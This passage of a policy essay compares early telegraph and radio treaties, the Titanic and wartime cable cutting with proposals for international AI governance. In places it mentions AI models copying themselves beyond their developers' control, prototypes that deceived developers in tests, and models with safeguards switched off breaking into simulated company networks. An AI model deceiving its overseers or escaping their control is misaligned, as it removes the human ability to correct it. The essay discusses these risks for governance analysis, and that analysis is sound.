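The companies were right that the details would go out of date, as *International Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin* (1912) shows. The volume prints the 1906 treaty alongside governments' proposals for the London conference.

The 1906 regulations had made 300 metres the normal wave for ships. Austria reported that most ships now used 600 metres, and that many had to add condensers to their aerials to get down to 300, which shortened their range. Italy wanted to make 400 metres the normal wave instead, because operators commonly used it. Austria also said that most modern merchant ships had two-kilowatt sets, twice the normal limit.

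But these complaints also weaken the companies' case. The treaty had not stopped equipment from advancing, which is why governments could report that it had. Stations could choose their own apparatus, and ships could already use waves of up to 600 metres. At London, governments made 600 metres the normal wave and kept the one-kilowatt limit for normal conditions.

Some of the new proposals would have done more harm than the old rules. Italy wanted to require transmitters that produced a musical note, which operators could hear more easily through atmospheric noise. The note came from rapid, regular sparks, so the rule could have obstructed continuous-wave transmitters, which did not use sparks. The conference did not adopt it. Italy was more careful about radio on balloons and aeroplanes, and suggested defining such stations but waiting for more experience with them before making detailed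 rules.

The London delegates were also cautious about tuning. According to Howeth, the Americans wanted to require sharp tuning, but other countries lacked suitable transmitters. The London regulations therefore asked only for waves "as pure and as little damped as possible". In August 1912 Congress gave American stations a number. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the heights of two successive oscillations, the logarithmic decrement is

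*δ* = ln(*A*₁/*A*₂)

The law set a maximum of 0.2, except for distress messages, so each oscillation had to be at least 82 per cent as high as the one before. A wave that dies away more slowly occupies a narrower band. The American rule was specific, but it set a limit on interference and let engineers meet it with any equipment, much as Clay had suggested.

Radio then developed quickly under the treaty. In 1915 American engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris, and regular broadcasting began around 1920. Nobody can know what inventors would have done without the rules, but it is hard to find a major improvement that the rules prevented.

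Regulators' forecasts were still poor. In 1911 Todd, of the US Navy, wanted to ban radio between places already linked by telegraph, and thought anyone planning to compete with the wires overland was either very optimistic or dishonest. Congress left this ban out of the 1912 law, but it did confine most amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which engineers then considered nearly useless. In 1923 amateurs exchanged messages across the Atlantic at about 100 metres, and these short waves became the basis of long-distance radio.

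The officials of 1908 won most of the argument, but they relied too much on revision. Governments did not revise the general radio rules for fifteen years after 1912, mainly because of the war.

### The *Republic* and the law of 1910

On 23 January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided with the Italian steamer *Florida* in fog off Nantucket. Flooding disabled the *Republic*'s generators, but the ship's only radio operator called for help using storage batteries. A Marconi coast station passed the call to other ships, and rescuers transferred about 1,650 people from the two vessels. Howeth puts the number lost from the *Republic* at six.

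The rescue persuaded the public that passenger ships needed radio. Members of Congress introduced three bills within two weeks, and on 8 February President Roosevelt asked for immediate legislation. But shipowners feared that radio companies would combine to raise prices, and officials wanted to make all companies exchange emergency messages. Congress ran out of time to pass a bill in March.

The Radio Ship Act became law in June 1910 and took effect in July 1911, almost two and a half years after the collision. It required ocean-going ships carrying 50 or more people to have a radio with a range of at least 100 miles and one skilled operator, unless they sailed between ports less than 200 miles apart.

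Under Section 2 of the act, a ship's radio did not count as efficient unless the company that installed it agreed in writing to exchange messages with other systems, and did so. This text, reprinted in Department of Commerce (1914), a collection of American radio laws, contradicts Howeth's claim that the act did nothing to make companies exchange messages. The *Republic* disaster therefore led Congress to put part of the Berlin treaty's main duty into American law before the Senate accepted the treaty.

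The act still left operators free to interfere with each other, and a ship with one operator had nobody listening while that person slept. Howeth thinks the act also reassured the public, which took pressure off Congress to do more. After a disaster, lawmakers can fix its most visible cause and then lose interest in related problems.

### The *Prinz Joachim*

The steamer *Prinz Joachim*, bound from New York to Jamaica, struck a reef in the Bahamas at 3.45 a.m. on 23 November 1911. Six shore stations answered its radio calls, including one in New York, 1,100 miles away, but no ship did. The passengers learned that many ships had a single operator, who usually slept between 1.30 and 6 a.m. At about 9 a.m. the *Prinz Joachim* contacted a ship about 80 miles away, which refused to help. The *Virginia* answered after 2 p.m. and came to the rescue.

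One of the passengers was William Jennings Bryan, who had run for president three times and had many allies in the new Congress. The following spring, he helped speed up a bill to amend the Radio Ship Act. Congress was already considering the bill when the *Titanic* sank.

### What the *Titanic* changed

The *Titanic* sank in the early hours of 15 April 1912 after hitting an iceberg, and more than 1,500 people died. By Howeth's account, the *Californian* was no more than 20 miles away. Its operator had tried to warn the *Titanic* about the ice, had been told to shut up, and had gone off duty after 16 hours. The *Carpathia*, 58 miles away, heard the distress call only because its operator was still listening for news after his watch should have ended. It rescued 712 people. Over the next day, chatter from other operators made it hard for the *Carpathia* to communicate with the shore.

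When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, the Berlin radio treaty had been in force since 1908, and governments had already arranged to revise it in London. The US Senate had approved the treaty on 3 April, after the treaty's members withdrew the American invitation to the London conference. These dates do not fit the claim in Digital Watch's *Why ITU's legacy still shapes our digital world* that the disaster brought swift international regulation of radio "after years of stagnation", or the related claim that it brought the United States into the treaty.

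Howeth also argues that the disaster did not produce the American licensing law of August 1912, because a Senate subcommittee had finished work on the bill before the sinking. The disaster did ensure that the bill passed.

The *Titanic* had a clearer effect on the amended Radio Ship Act, which became law on 23 July 1912, 99 days after the sinking. Passenger ships now needed at least two operators, with one on duty at all times, and enough reserve power to transmit for four hours. On cargo ships, a crew member who could recognise a distress call could replace the second operator.

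The London conference changed the international rules in several ways:

| Subject | Berlin, 1906 | London, 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| Listening at sea | No fixed watch for ships | Constant watch for one class; for a second, the first ten minutes of each hour when the station was closed; none for a third |
| Reserve power | No requirement | At least six hours for the first two classes, with a range of 80 or 50 nautical miles |
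| Distress traffic | Other stations stopped sending | They also followed the instructions of the ship in distress |
| Operators | A certificate for each operator | At least two with first-class certificates on ships with a constant watch |

Australia and Italy had probably proposed some of these measures before the *Titanic* sank, rather than in the seven weeks that followed. Australia's written proposals included a reserve battery that could work for six hours, and Italy wanted ships to listen for the first fifteen minutes of each hour. The volume containing these proposals dates them only to 1912, but Italy's text treats the conference as some way off and justifies the watch without mentioning the sinking. The disaster made it much harder for other governments to turn the proposals down.

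The new rules still had gaps. A ship in the second class could go 50 minutes without listening. That was short enough to catch a distress call from a ship like the *Titanic*, which stayed afloat for more than two hours, but could be too long for a ship that sank in half an hour. Each government also decided which class its ships belonged to. When a member of Parliament asked that July whether British naval stations would listen for merchant ships in distress, the minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer, according to Hansard (1912).

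The US Senate approved the London treaty less than seven months after it was signed, compared with 65 months for the Berlin treaty. The sinking of the *Titanic* probably helped, although the main political fight was over by then.

The London delegates could decide how ships used radio but could not require ships to carry it. They unanimously asked governments to require it for certain classes of ship, preferably under similar laws. Governments did this in January 1914 through a separate convention on safety at sea. The Spectator (1929) called the conference that produced it the immediate sequel to the wreck. The convention required radio on merchant ships with 50 or more people aboard, with some exemptions. The Spectator (1914) reported that ships of this size on transatlantic routes would have to keep a continuous watch, and that every ship would need a place in a boat or on a raft for everyone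 aboard. Governments also agreed on a North Atlantic ice patrol run by the United States, according to Papers Past's *Safety at Sea*.

The First World War stopped the convention from taking effect as planned, and governments did not sign a replacement until 1929. The ice patrol went ahead because it needed only one country to run it and others to help pay for it.

### Would a disaster produce an AI agreement?

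Digital Watch suggests that "Titanic moments" could force urgent global agreements on AI. Whether they do depends on how much work governments have done beforehand. After the *Titanic* sank, governments needed only 81 days to agree on new radio rules, because they already had a treaty, a conference date and written proposals. The convention on safety at sea took 21 months. It covered more subjects, including lifeboats and ship construction, but governments also had no earlier treaty of this kind to revise.

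It also helped that the cause was easy to understand. A sleeping operator was plainly dangerous, and hiring a second one was affordable. An AI accident could be much harder to explain. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the developer might blame the hospital's settings, the hospital might blame the model, and both might suspect an intruder. If the accident affected several countries, each government might trust only its own investigators. Governments could prepare by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do and by agreeing in advance who will examine those records.

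On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research on their successors. The letter resembles Australia's battery proposal more than the response to a disaster, because its signatories want a way to slow down to exist before anyone urgently needs it. Governments that disagree about the danger could still support this work before an accident, since the few weeks afterwards would be too short to design and test a reliable way to verify a slowdown.

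The employees' letter has 1,100 signatures, but it does not bind their companies, and the number of colleagues who disagree is unknown. Still, the signatories know the work firsthand, and their request is modest. Governments could combine these tools with a legal text, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, and have a measure ready to adopt.

### AI's speed and the speed of treaties

The London delegates thought at least five years should pass before their next conference. That interval would be far too long for AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent seven months earlier.

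Cybersecurity has changed even faster. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April. The December tests had no active defenders, and the developers' safeguards were off, so they do not show how often an attack on a real company would succeed. Still, the change took less than eight months, while the London radio treaty took almost twelve months to come into force after it was signed.

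Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates how quickly the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing. Governments signed the Berlin and London treaties 68 months apart. At Epoch's rate, quarterly sales of computing power would grow over such a period by a factor of

2^(68/9) ≈ 190

A rule based on today's equipment would probably become outdated faster than the 300-metre wave did. However, the growth in computing power may slow, and 190 times as much computing power does not make models 190 times as capable or as dangerous.

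In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to worry less about these figures. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), gives this view some support. It found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent.

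The *Californian* had a working radio and was close enough to hear the *Titanic*'s distress calls, but nobody was employed to listen at night, a problem that better transmitters would not have solved.

When organisations are slow to adopt AI, governments have time to deal with some of its effects, such as changes in employment or the use of AI in courts. Slow adoption gives less protection against a criminal group that uses a model to attack computer networks, because the group does not need a hospital or a ministry to change how it works. The delay is also shorter inside an AI company, which can use a better model in its own research long before most customers have learned to use it.

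Kapoor and colleagues do not rule out such dangers. They take the automation of AI research seriously and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. For computer networks, resilience would include faster repairs, tested backups and ways to run essential services by hand. These measures are the equivalent of lifeboats and reserve batteries, and a country can introduce them without waiting for a treaty.

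### When there is no second conference

Radio regulators learned from three serious accidents in a little over three years. Shipping continued after each accident, and governments could change the rules before the next one. But if an AI model helped someone start a severe pandemic, or copied itself to computers that its developer did not control, a later conference might be unable to undo the harm.

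If each serious AI accident had a one-in-ten chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that none of the first three was irreversible would be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the calculation shows why learning from accidents is a poor plan when even a small share of them could be irreversible.

Lamb's objection is strongest here, because governments would have to restrict something before seeing it cause the harm they feared. They could be wrong and give up useful research without preventing any harm. That is a good reason to wait for evidence and revise the rules later if society can repair the harm. If it cannot, a mistaken pause would usually do less damage than a mistaken decision to continue, provided that the pause was short and governments had to justify extending it.

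Governments could agree in advance on what would trigger such a pause. For example, if evaluators found that a model could do most of the work of designing its successor without human help, a fixed waiting period would start automatically, without a new conference or vote. Experts could update the test as models changed, within limits the governments had already accepted.

An AI agreement should also have carefully designed rules for withdrawal. The right to leave the radio treaty on a year's notice reassured governments that feared being stuck with bad rules. With a similar clause in an agreement limiting AI training, a country could spend that year preparing chips and data centres, then start a large training run the day its obligations ended. The notice period would be safer if inspections continued throughout it and the other members could begin their own preparations as soon as the country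 gave notice.

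## What states kept outside the agreements: censorship, secrecy and war

The telegraph and radio conventions let governments read, block and hide messages for security reasons, and put very few limits on armed forces. A government had to give a year's notice to leave the 1906 radio treaty, but in a crisis it could stop exchanging messages the same day without leaving.

### Stopping a telegram or suspending a line

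Article 1 of the St Petersburg telegraph convention of 1875 gave everyone the right to use the international telegraph, and in Article 2 governments promised to keep telegrams secret. Later articles, which Howeth reprints, allowed broad exceptions. Under Article 7, a government could stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws, public order or good morals. Article 8 let it suspend the service indefinitely, completely or only for certain lines and kinds of message, as long as it told the other governments immediately.

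A government did not have to justify either step, and under Article 3 it accepted no responsibility for the service. Officials had to read a telegram to decide whether it was dangerous, so Article 7 weakened the promise of secrecy as well as the right to send messages.

Under Article 6, governments could always send telegrams in code, but private senders could do so only between two countries that both allowed it. A third country that banned private codes still had to let these telegrams cross its territory unless it had suspended the service. Government telegrams, including those from army and navy commanders, went ahead of everyone else's.

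The delegates at Berlin applied all these articles to radio through Article 17 of the 1906 convention.

### Naval stations and secret equipment

Under Article 21 of the same convention, governments kept their "entire liberty" over stations that did not serve the public, especially naval and military ones. These stations only had to avoid disturbing other stations as far as possible and give distress calls absolute priority. The other rules depended on a station's use rather than its owner, so a naval station that also handled public messages had to follow the public rules on transmission and rates for that part of its work.

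Article 7 of the radio convention allowed secrecy at public stations too. Governments had to publish the details of a station's regular equipment, but they could install other devices for "special wireless communication" without describing them. A coast station that took passengers' telegrams could therefore contain a secret military set, and other governments had no right to look for it.

Navies already relied heavily on radio. By 1909, all ninety German warships carried it (Tworek 2014, *Wireless Telegraphy*). Navies had also learned to use interference as a weapon. In April 1904, Russian operators at Port Arthur jammed the signals of Japanese ships that were directing gunfire at the harbour. The words "as far as possible" gave navies considerable latitude to do this again.

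### Cables in peace and war

Governments protected undersea cables through a separate treaty, which 26 states signed in Paris on 14 March 1884. The treaty, as translated in Britain's *Submarine Telegraph Act, 1885*, made it a punishable offence to break a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence, unless the crew was trying to save lives or the ship. Ships had to stay at least one nautical mile from a vessel repairing a cable. A fisherman who sacrificed a net to avoid damaging a cable could claim compensation from the cable's owner.

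The cable treaty also gave naval officers a power that the radio treaties did not. Officers who suspected a foreign ship of an offence could demand proof of its nationality and write a report for use in court. But normally only the ship's own country could try the case, and officers could not use this power against another country's warships.

The *Convention for the Protection of Submarine Cables*, which took effect on 1 May 1888 according to the American text, protected cables from careless captains. But Article 15 left states at war completely free to act as they wished, so the treaty did not protect cables from enemy navies.

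The American navy cut cables during the war with Spain in 1898. Although British companies owned much of the world's network, the British government accepted that cutting a neutral's cable could be a proper military measure, because it wanted the same right in a future war, according to War on the Rocks' *Silencing the Enemy*.

### August 1914

In 1912 British planners decided to cut Germany's cables at the start of any war between the two countries. The coded order reached Dover just after midnight on 5 August 1914, about an hour after Britain entered the war. By 3.15 a.m. the cable ship *Alert* was dragging a hook along the seabed. Older accounts name the *Telconia* instead.

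After the *Alert* cut Germany's undersea cables, Germany could still send telegrams overland to neutral neighbours, but its messages to other continents had to go by radio or over cables that its enemies could tap. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* slightly overstates this when it says the ship cut off almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world within hours.

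British censors were already working in cable stations from Cornwall to Hong Kong. The BBC reports that 180 censors in the United Kingdom handled 50,000 messages a day. That is about 278 messages each, which would leave less than two minutes per message in an eight-hour shift. Another 400 censors worked at 120 stations overseas.

Other governments took similar measures, according to the European history encyclopaedia EHNE. On 1 August Germany banned private codes and disconnected its international telephone lines. Callers within Germany had to speak German. The same day, neutral Denmark secretly ordered telegraph staff to intercept "sensational and false messages" about conditions there. Merchants suffered because they used codes to shorten telegrams, and censors were suspicious even of plain figures for quantities and prices. Most countries that had experimented with radio seized private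 sets.

The 1875 convention permitted most of the censorship, and Article 15 of the cable treaty exempted the *Alert*'s wartime cable cutting. The international service broke down in 1914 largely because governments used the freedoms they had kept.

Cutting the cables also made radio stations more valuable, so they became targets. Australian troops attacked a German station on the island of New Britain in September 1914, and by October the British had destroyed another on Yap, in the Pacific. Germany used its powerful station at Nauen, near Berlin, to send news to a German-built station at Sayville, New York. The American navy supervised Sayville while the United States was neutral, and marines seized it when the country entered the war in April 1917. Tworek notes that by then Nauen had a range of more than 11,000 kilometres, so Germany no longer needed Sayville to reach South America or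 Asia.

Britain's control of the cables gave its codebreakers their best-known success. In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, sent a coded proposal for an alliance with Mexico by way of Copenhagen and London. British codebreakers read it, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war. In 1918 the German navy sent submarines with special gear to cut Atlantic cables. According to War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth*, they never cut enough at once to have a decisive effect, but they worsened a capacity shortage that was already slowing American military and diplomatic messages.

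### Cooperation after the war

After the First World War, governments resumed international telegraphy under their prewar agreements. The Treaty of Versailles put the 1875 telegraph convention and the 1884 cable convention back into force between Germany and the victors. The members of the telegraph union met in Paris in 1925, and Germany signed the Washington radio treaty in 1927.

At Versailles, however, the victors took over many of Germany's overseas cables and required Germany to accept any new radio convention concluded within five years, even one it had no part in writing. Article 197 also banned political news broadcasts from three named German stations for three months. The German Foreign Office instead used a fourth station, at Norddeich, which the article did not mention.

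The United States and Britain, former allies, were also rivals. Woodrow Wilson's administration promoted a single communications convention, but it also objected to American companies working with British ones, supported a national radio monopoly and used warships to stop a cable from landing at Miami, according to a summary of the historian Jonathan Winkler's *Nexus*. It wanted common rules without having to depend on Britain's network again.

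At the post-war conferences, governments kept their old freedoms rather than restrict wartime censorship or protect neutral cables. The ITU's constitution still lets members stop private telegrams and suspend services, and gives them "entire freedom" over military radio.

### What the exclusions made possible

Leaving security out probably made it much easier for hostile governments to agree. Russia and Japan both signed the radio convention in November 1906, 14 months after they had made peace. Without Article 21, they would have had to publish their warships' wavelengths and accept routine messages from each other's ships, which few navies would have agreed to do.

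Article 21 may also have reassured Britain. If Elizabeth Bruton is right that the navy's wish for secrecy shaped British policy, the article gave the navy most of what it wanted. But it was not enough on its own, since Britain also kept the right to exempt some coast stations from the duty to exchange messages.

On a less favourable reading, the agreements never governed the rivalry that mattered most. *Introduction*, Tworek and Müller's essay on the history of international communications policy, describes how the telegraph and postal unions succeeded in managing infrastructure but failed to agree on the content of messages or on what should happen to the network in wartime. The agreements set detailed rules for merchants' telegrams but left the great powers free to cut the cables that carried them.

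This describes the treaties' limits fairly, but it is a weaker criticism of the telegraph union, whose members had set out to exchange telegrams. A navy's secret codes did not stop a merchant in Vienna from wiring Paris in peacetime. Governments also agreed on a few wartime rules in other treaties. The Hague conventions of 1907 banned belligerents from setting up radio stations on neutral territory. They also allowed an occupying army to seize or destroy cables to neutral territory only when absolutely necessary, and required it to settle compensation when peace came.

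The exclusions would have been far more serious if the members had been trying to restrain one another. A treaty to limit naval radio, for example, would have been pointless if it exempted navies.

### Were the rules only technical?

Officials could separate telegraph rules from security more easily because they regarded the rules as technical. The legal historian Miloš Vec similarly describes how governments that disagreed about high politics could cooperate in the postal union of 1874 because they treated the mail as a technical and administrative matter.

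Even the postal union had disputes. France did not sign in 1874 because the new rules threatened its income from carrying other countries' mail, and joined only later. Still, a disagreement over postage was easier to settle than one over territory, and calling postage a technical subject helped keep postal disputes separate from territorial ones.

*Network Power* (2008), by the legal theorist David Grewal, gives a reason to doubt that such rules are ever neutral. A standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so outsiders face growing pressure to join even if they prefer a different one. Nobody forces them, but eventually they have no practical alternative. Whoever shaped the standard early on therefore has power over people who had no part in choosing it.

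The radio regulations of 1906 kept ordinary coast stations off wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which left that range largely to armed forces. Navies thus got a large part of the usable spectrum without having to share it with the public, through a rule that looks like an engineering decision.

Drawing on Frank Beyersdorf's research into Anglo-American disputes of the 1940s, Tworek and Müller write that labelling standards "technical" was itself a political act because the label hid the politics.

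Vec's account explains how the label helped governments to agree, and Grewal's theory explains why the result could still favour some of them. Grewal's point is more useful for some standards than for others. The choice of SOS as the distress signal disadvantaged almost nobody, while the choice of wavelengths decided who could transmit. With AI, engineers could likewise choose the format of an incident report without much controversy, but if governments asked them to define a "military" AI system in a technical annex, they would be deciding how much of the agreement applied to armies.

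### Security exclusions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as ministries. The reasons given in the Act's preamble are that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

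The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act does not apply to image-recognition software that a company sells only to an army, but it does apply if the company also sells the software to the police. If an army buys an ordinary civilian system and uses it to choose targets, the Act does not cover that use, but the company still has duties for the civilian product.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

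| Agreement | What it leaves out | What it still requires there |
|---|---|---|
| Cable convention, 1884 | Acts of states at war | Nothing |
| Radio convention, 1906 | Naval and military stations | Avoiding interference, answering distress calls, and following public rules when handling public messages |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Nothing |
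| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | National defence | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | National security activities, if a government chooses | Respect for international law and democratic institutions |

Of these agreements, only the radio convention gave armed forces specific safety duties. There were two, and both helped everyone at sea while revealing almost nothing about a fleet. Neither AI agreement gives armed forces a similar duty, such as warning other countries if a model escapes its operators' control.

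### One model for civilians and soldiers

A naval radio station stood in one place or travelled on one ship, but a developer can copy a general-purpose AI model and supply it to a bank, a hospital and an army at the same time. Several leading developers already sell to the US Department of Defense as well as to the public.

The British cyber tests of December 2026 show how little may separate the two uses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the simulated company network had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

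The models' safeguards were off in these tests, which points to a difficulty for any purely civilian agreement. The models have the ability, and their developers can decide which customers get a model without safeguards. A company that wants to repair its own network and an intelligence agency that wants to break into someone else's may ask for much the same thing.

The institute is part of Britain's science department. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, responded to the institute's results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A civilian test had produced information that mattered to national security, and it would have made little sense to withhold it from either the civilian or the security side.

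Ashdown (2021), in *CS Alert*, argues that Britain's cutting of Germany's cables can help people understand offensive cyber operations today. But Britain waited until war had begun, whereas states can now break into one another's networks in peacetime and deny it. The 1884 treaty depended on a clear line between peace and war. If an AI agreement suspended its rules only for belligerents, governments would argue about when the exception began.

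### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, the companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

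*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will not publish their methods. The case for withholding them is strong, because publication could help attackers before banks, hospitals and governments have changed their systems. Both plan to finish their own switch to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

The secrecy puts other countries at a disadvantage. Article 7 of the radio convention let a government hide its own equipment, whereas here two companies and one government know about weaknesses in systems that people use all over the world. Nothing in the companies' statement suggests that the United States is using the weaknesses to spy. But other governments remember what Britain did with its control of the cables, and they have no way to check whether the United States is spying.

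Anthropic and OpenAI also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. If one of them finds the same weaknesses, its government may not tell anyone. An international agreement could set a deadline for warning other governments that they need to replace a system, without requiring anyone to explain how to break it. Intelligence agencies would dislike the deadline, because a weakness loses its value to them once everyone has fixed it.

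### Where a civilian agreement could work

Governments could leave armed forces out of many AI rules without much harm. A common format for civilian agents would still be useful if armies used their own. Rules on testing medical systems or reporting accidents in civilian services would still be useful too. In these cases the exclusion would work much as it did for telegrams.

A limit on dangerous training is different, because a model trained in a military data centre could be just as dangerous as one trained by a company. Developers also often train a general-purpose model before anyone has decided on all its uses, so a rule that applied only once a model was in civilian use would come too late.

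A military exclusion would also make cheating easy. In the earlier example, a country had a million declared chips and a prohibited training run needed 30,000. If the government could keep inspectors away from 5 per cent of its chips by calling them military, it would have 50,000 to use in secret.

The same problem would arise if an AI agreement copied Article 8 of the 1875 convention, which let governments suspend their telegraph service. A government that did so lost the use of the service, but it would lose nothing by suspending inspections of its data centres. It could then start a prohibited training run immediately, probably during the kind of crisis in which its rivals would most fear one.

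Armed forces can accept some limits without revealing everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors can enter military sites, and the host country may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Inspectors of military data centres could check the number of chips and the size of training runs without seeing what a model was for. This would be harder than inspecting a chemical store, since the software itself may be secret. Governments might still refuse, in which case they should not describe an agreement that covers only civilian AI as a limit on the most dangerous AI.

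## The argument from telecommunications to AI, premise by premise

People who recommend the telegraph union as a model for AI usually have in mind its cheaper telegrams, its regular conferences and the participation of rival empires. They are not thinking of its members' freedom to cut cables and suspend the service. How far the history supports them depends on what they use it to argue.

### Three uses of a precedent

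A single historical case can prove that something is possible. The telegraph union is a good counterexample to the claim that rival powers never accept common rules for a technology that is still changing. But it is proof only of what those states agreed to do. Their acceptance of a common table of charges does not show that they would have let foreign inspectors into their arsenals.

A historical case can also supply a design to copy. Someone drafting an AI treaty might put the lasting duties in a convention and the numbers in regulations because that seems sensible, whether or not it explains why the telegraph union lasted. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) uses ITU and the postal union in this way. If a Mars settlement's life support failed, its neighbours could help only if it called on an agreed channel and their emergency equipment fitted its ports, so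 rival settlements would need common standards for both. The argument for common ports depends on conditions on Mars, so it would hold even if historians were wrong about why ITU survived.

The most demanding way to use the precedent is as evidence about causes. Someone who argues that an AI body should keep to technical matters because this is why the telegraph union lasted has to know whether the union would have lasted if it had gone beyond them.

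Writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons use that precedent in equally varied ways. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and finds that many make arguments that do not depend on the two technologies being much alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some draw warnings from plans that failed, and some cite bold proposals from the 1940s to show that governments have taken such ideas seriously before. Hatz adds that we can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. These are good reasons to study history, but they do not justify recommending an institution because an earlier one succeeded.

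### Who makes the argument

Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, argues directly from telecommunications to AI in CircleID's *What Can We Learn From 160 Years of Tech Diplomacy at ITU?* Kurbalija argues that governments founded the ITU out of practical need, and that diplomacy has changed far more slowly than technology since. The article also argues that countries that shape technical standards gain economic and political power, and that without international accords, services such as ChatGPT would hit "digital walls" at every border.

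Kurbalija says history offers only a wider perspective. Digital Watch's summary of the post goes further and suggests that ITU's story "may hold the key to navigating our digital future".

ChatGPT is an awkward example because it spread to most of the world after November 2022 without any treaty on AI. It depends on cables and radio links that use ITU standards, but engineers outside ITU wrote the internet's basic protocols, so a global network does not always need a treaty organisation to write its rules.

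ITU also presents its past as a qualification for work on AI. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, its secretary-general, Bogdan-Martin (2026), promised to support the talks in Geneva as ITU had done for "every technology that has come before AI, since 1865". In *AI for Good Global Summit 2025*, Bogdan-Martin (2025) called standards a "shared technical language" for putting agreed principles into practice, and said that ITU had published more than 150 of them related to AI. The same speech mentioned prototypes that had deceived their developers in tests. A shared language would not prevent anyone from building such a system, though it would help engineers describe it.

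Mukherjee reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, has compared the different AI policies of Europe, the United States and China with GSM and CDMA, competing mobile phone standards that eventually converged. That took well over a decade, during which some travellers' phones did not work abroad. If governments took that long to agree on which AI systems are too dangerous, the harm could be much greater.

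Other writers who discuss international institutions for AI in general make little use of the telecommunications case. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws its lessons from trade, the environment and arms control, and mentions the ITU only in a list of bodies that already work on AI.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies: a commission of experts, an organisation that sets safety standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that gives more countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. Its examples for the standards organisation include the modern ITU, rather than the union of 1865, along with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and a body that combats money laundering. The paper is useful for testing the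 telegraph model but does not endorse it.

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. To justify an AI institution modelled on the early telecommunications agreements, it would need four premises:

1. The early agreements succeeded.
2. Their design caused the success.
3. AI shares the conditions on which the design depended.
4. Governments can take the useful features without the rest.

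### Did the agreements succeed?

The early international telecommunications agreements mostly achieved their own aims. Members exchanged telegrams under common rules for decades, and ships with different makes of radio eventually communicated with one another.

The growth in traffic is weaker evidence of the telegraph union's success than it looks, because traffic also grew in the United States, which never joined. Western Union, the largest American telegraph company, handled about 5.9 million messages in 1867 and 63 million in 1900. Some of the increase came from competitors it had bought, but most was new traffic. Its average charge fell from $1.09 to 31 cents over the same period, a drop of about half after adjusting for a fall of some 40 per cent in general US prices.

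British figures support the same conclusion. Inland telegrams rose from about 7 million in 1869 to nearly 10 million in 1871, after the Post Office took over the telegraph companies and charged a shilling for 20 words to any part of the country. After it cut the minimum charge to sixpence in 1885, traffic rose from 33 million to 50 million telegrams in two years. Lower rates attracted more customers, and a government could cut its inland rates without foreign agreement.

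The Atlantic is a fairer comparison because every telegram across it was international. In 1866 a 20-word message between Britain and the United States cost £20, or £1 a word. By 1888 the price had fallen 95 per cent, to a shilling a word. Private companies set these rates, and competition among them, including a price war in the 1880s, caused much of the fall.

The agreements therefore succeeded in giving members a common service that worked. The treaty was only one of the causes of the fall in prices and the growth in traffic.

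### Did their design cause the success?

By 1859 the two main groups of European states had accepted texts that contained most of the terms agreed at the Paris conference of 1865. Without that conference, they would probably have kept using three similar sets of rules. Those rules are a better baseline for judging the telegraph union than the 1840s, when clerks passed telegrams across frontiers by hand.

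Suppose, with invented numbers, that handling a telegram between two countries cost 10 units before any treaty, 5 under the agreements of the 1850s, and 4 under the 1865 convention that founded the union. International rules would have saved 6 units in total, but the convention would have saved only 1 of them. A reader who compared only 1848 with 1866 would mistakenly credit the convention with all 6.

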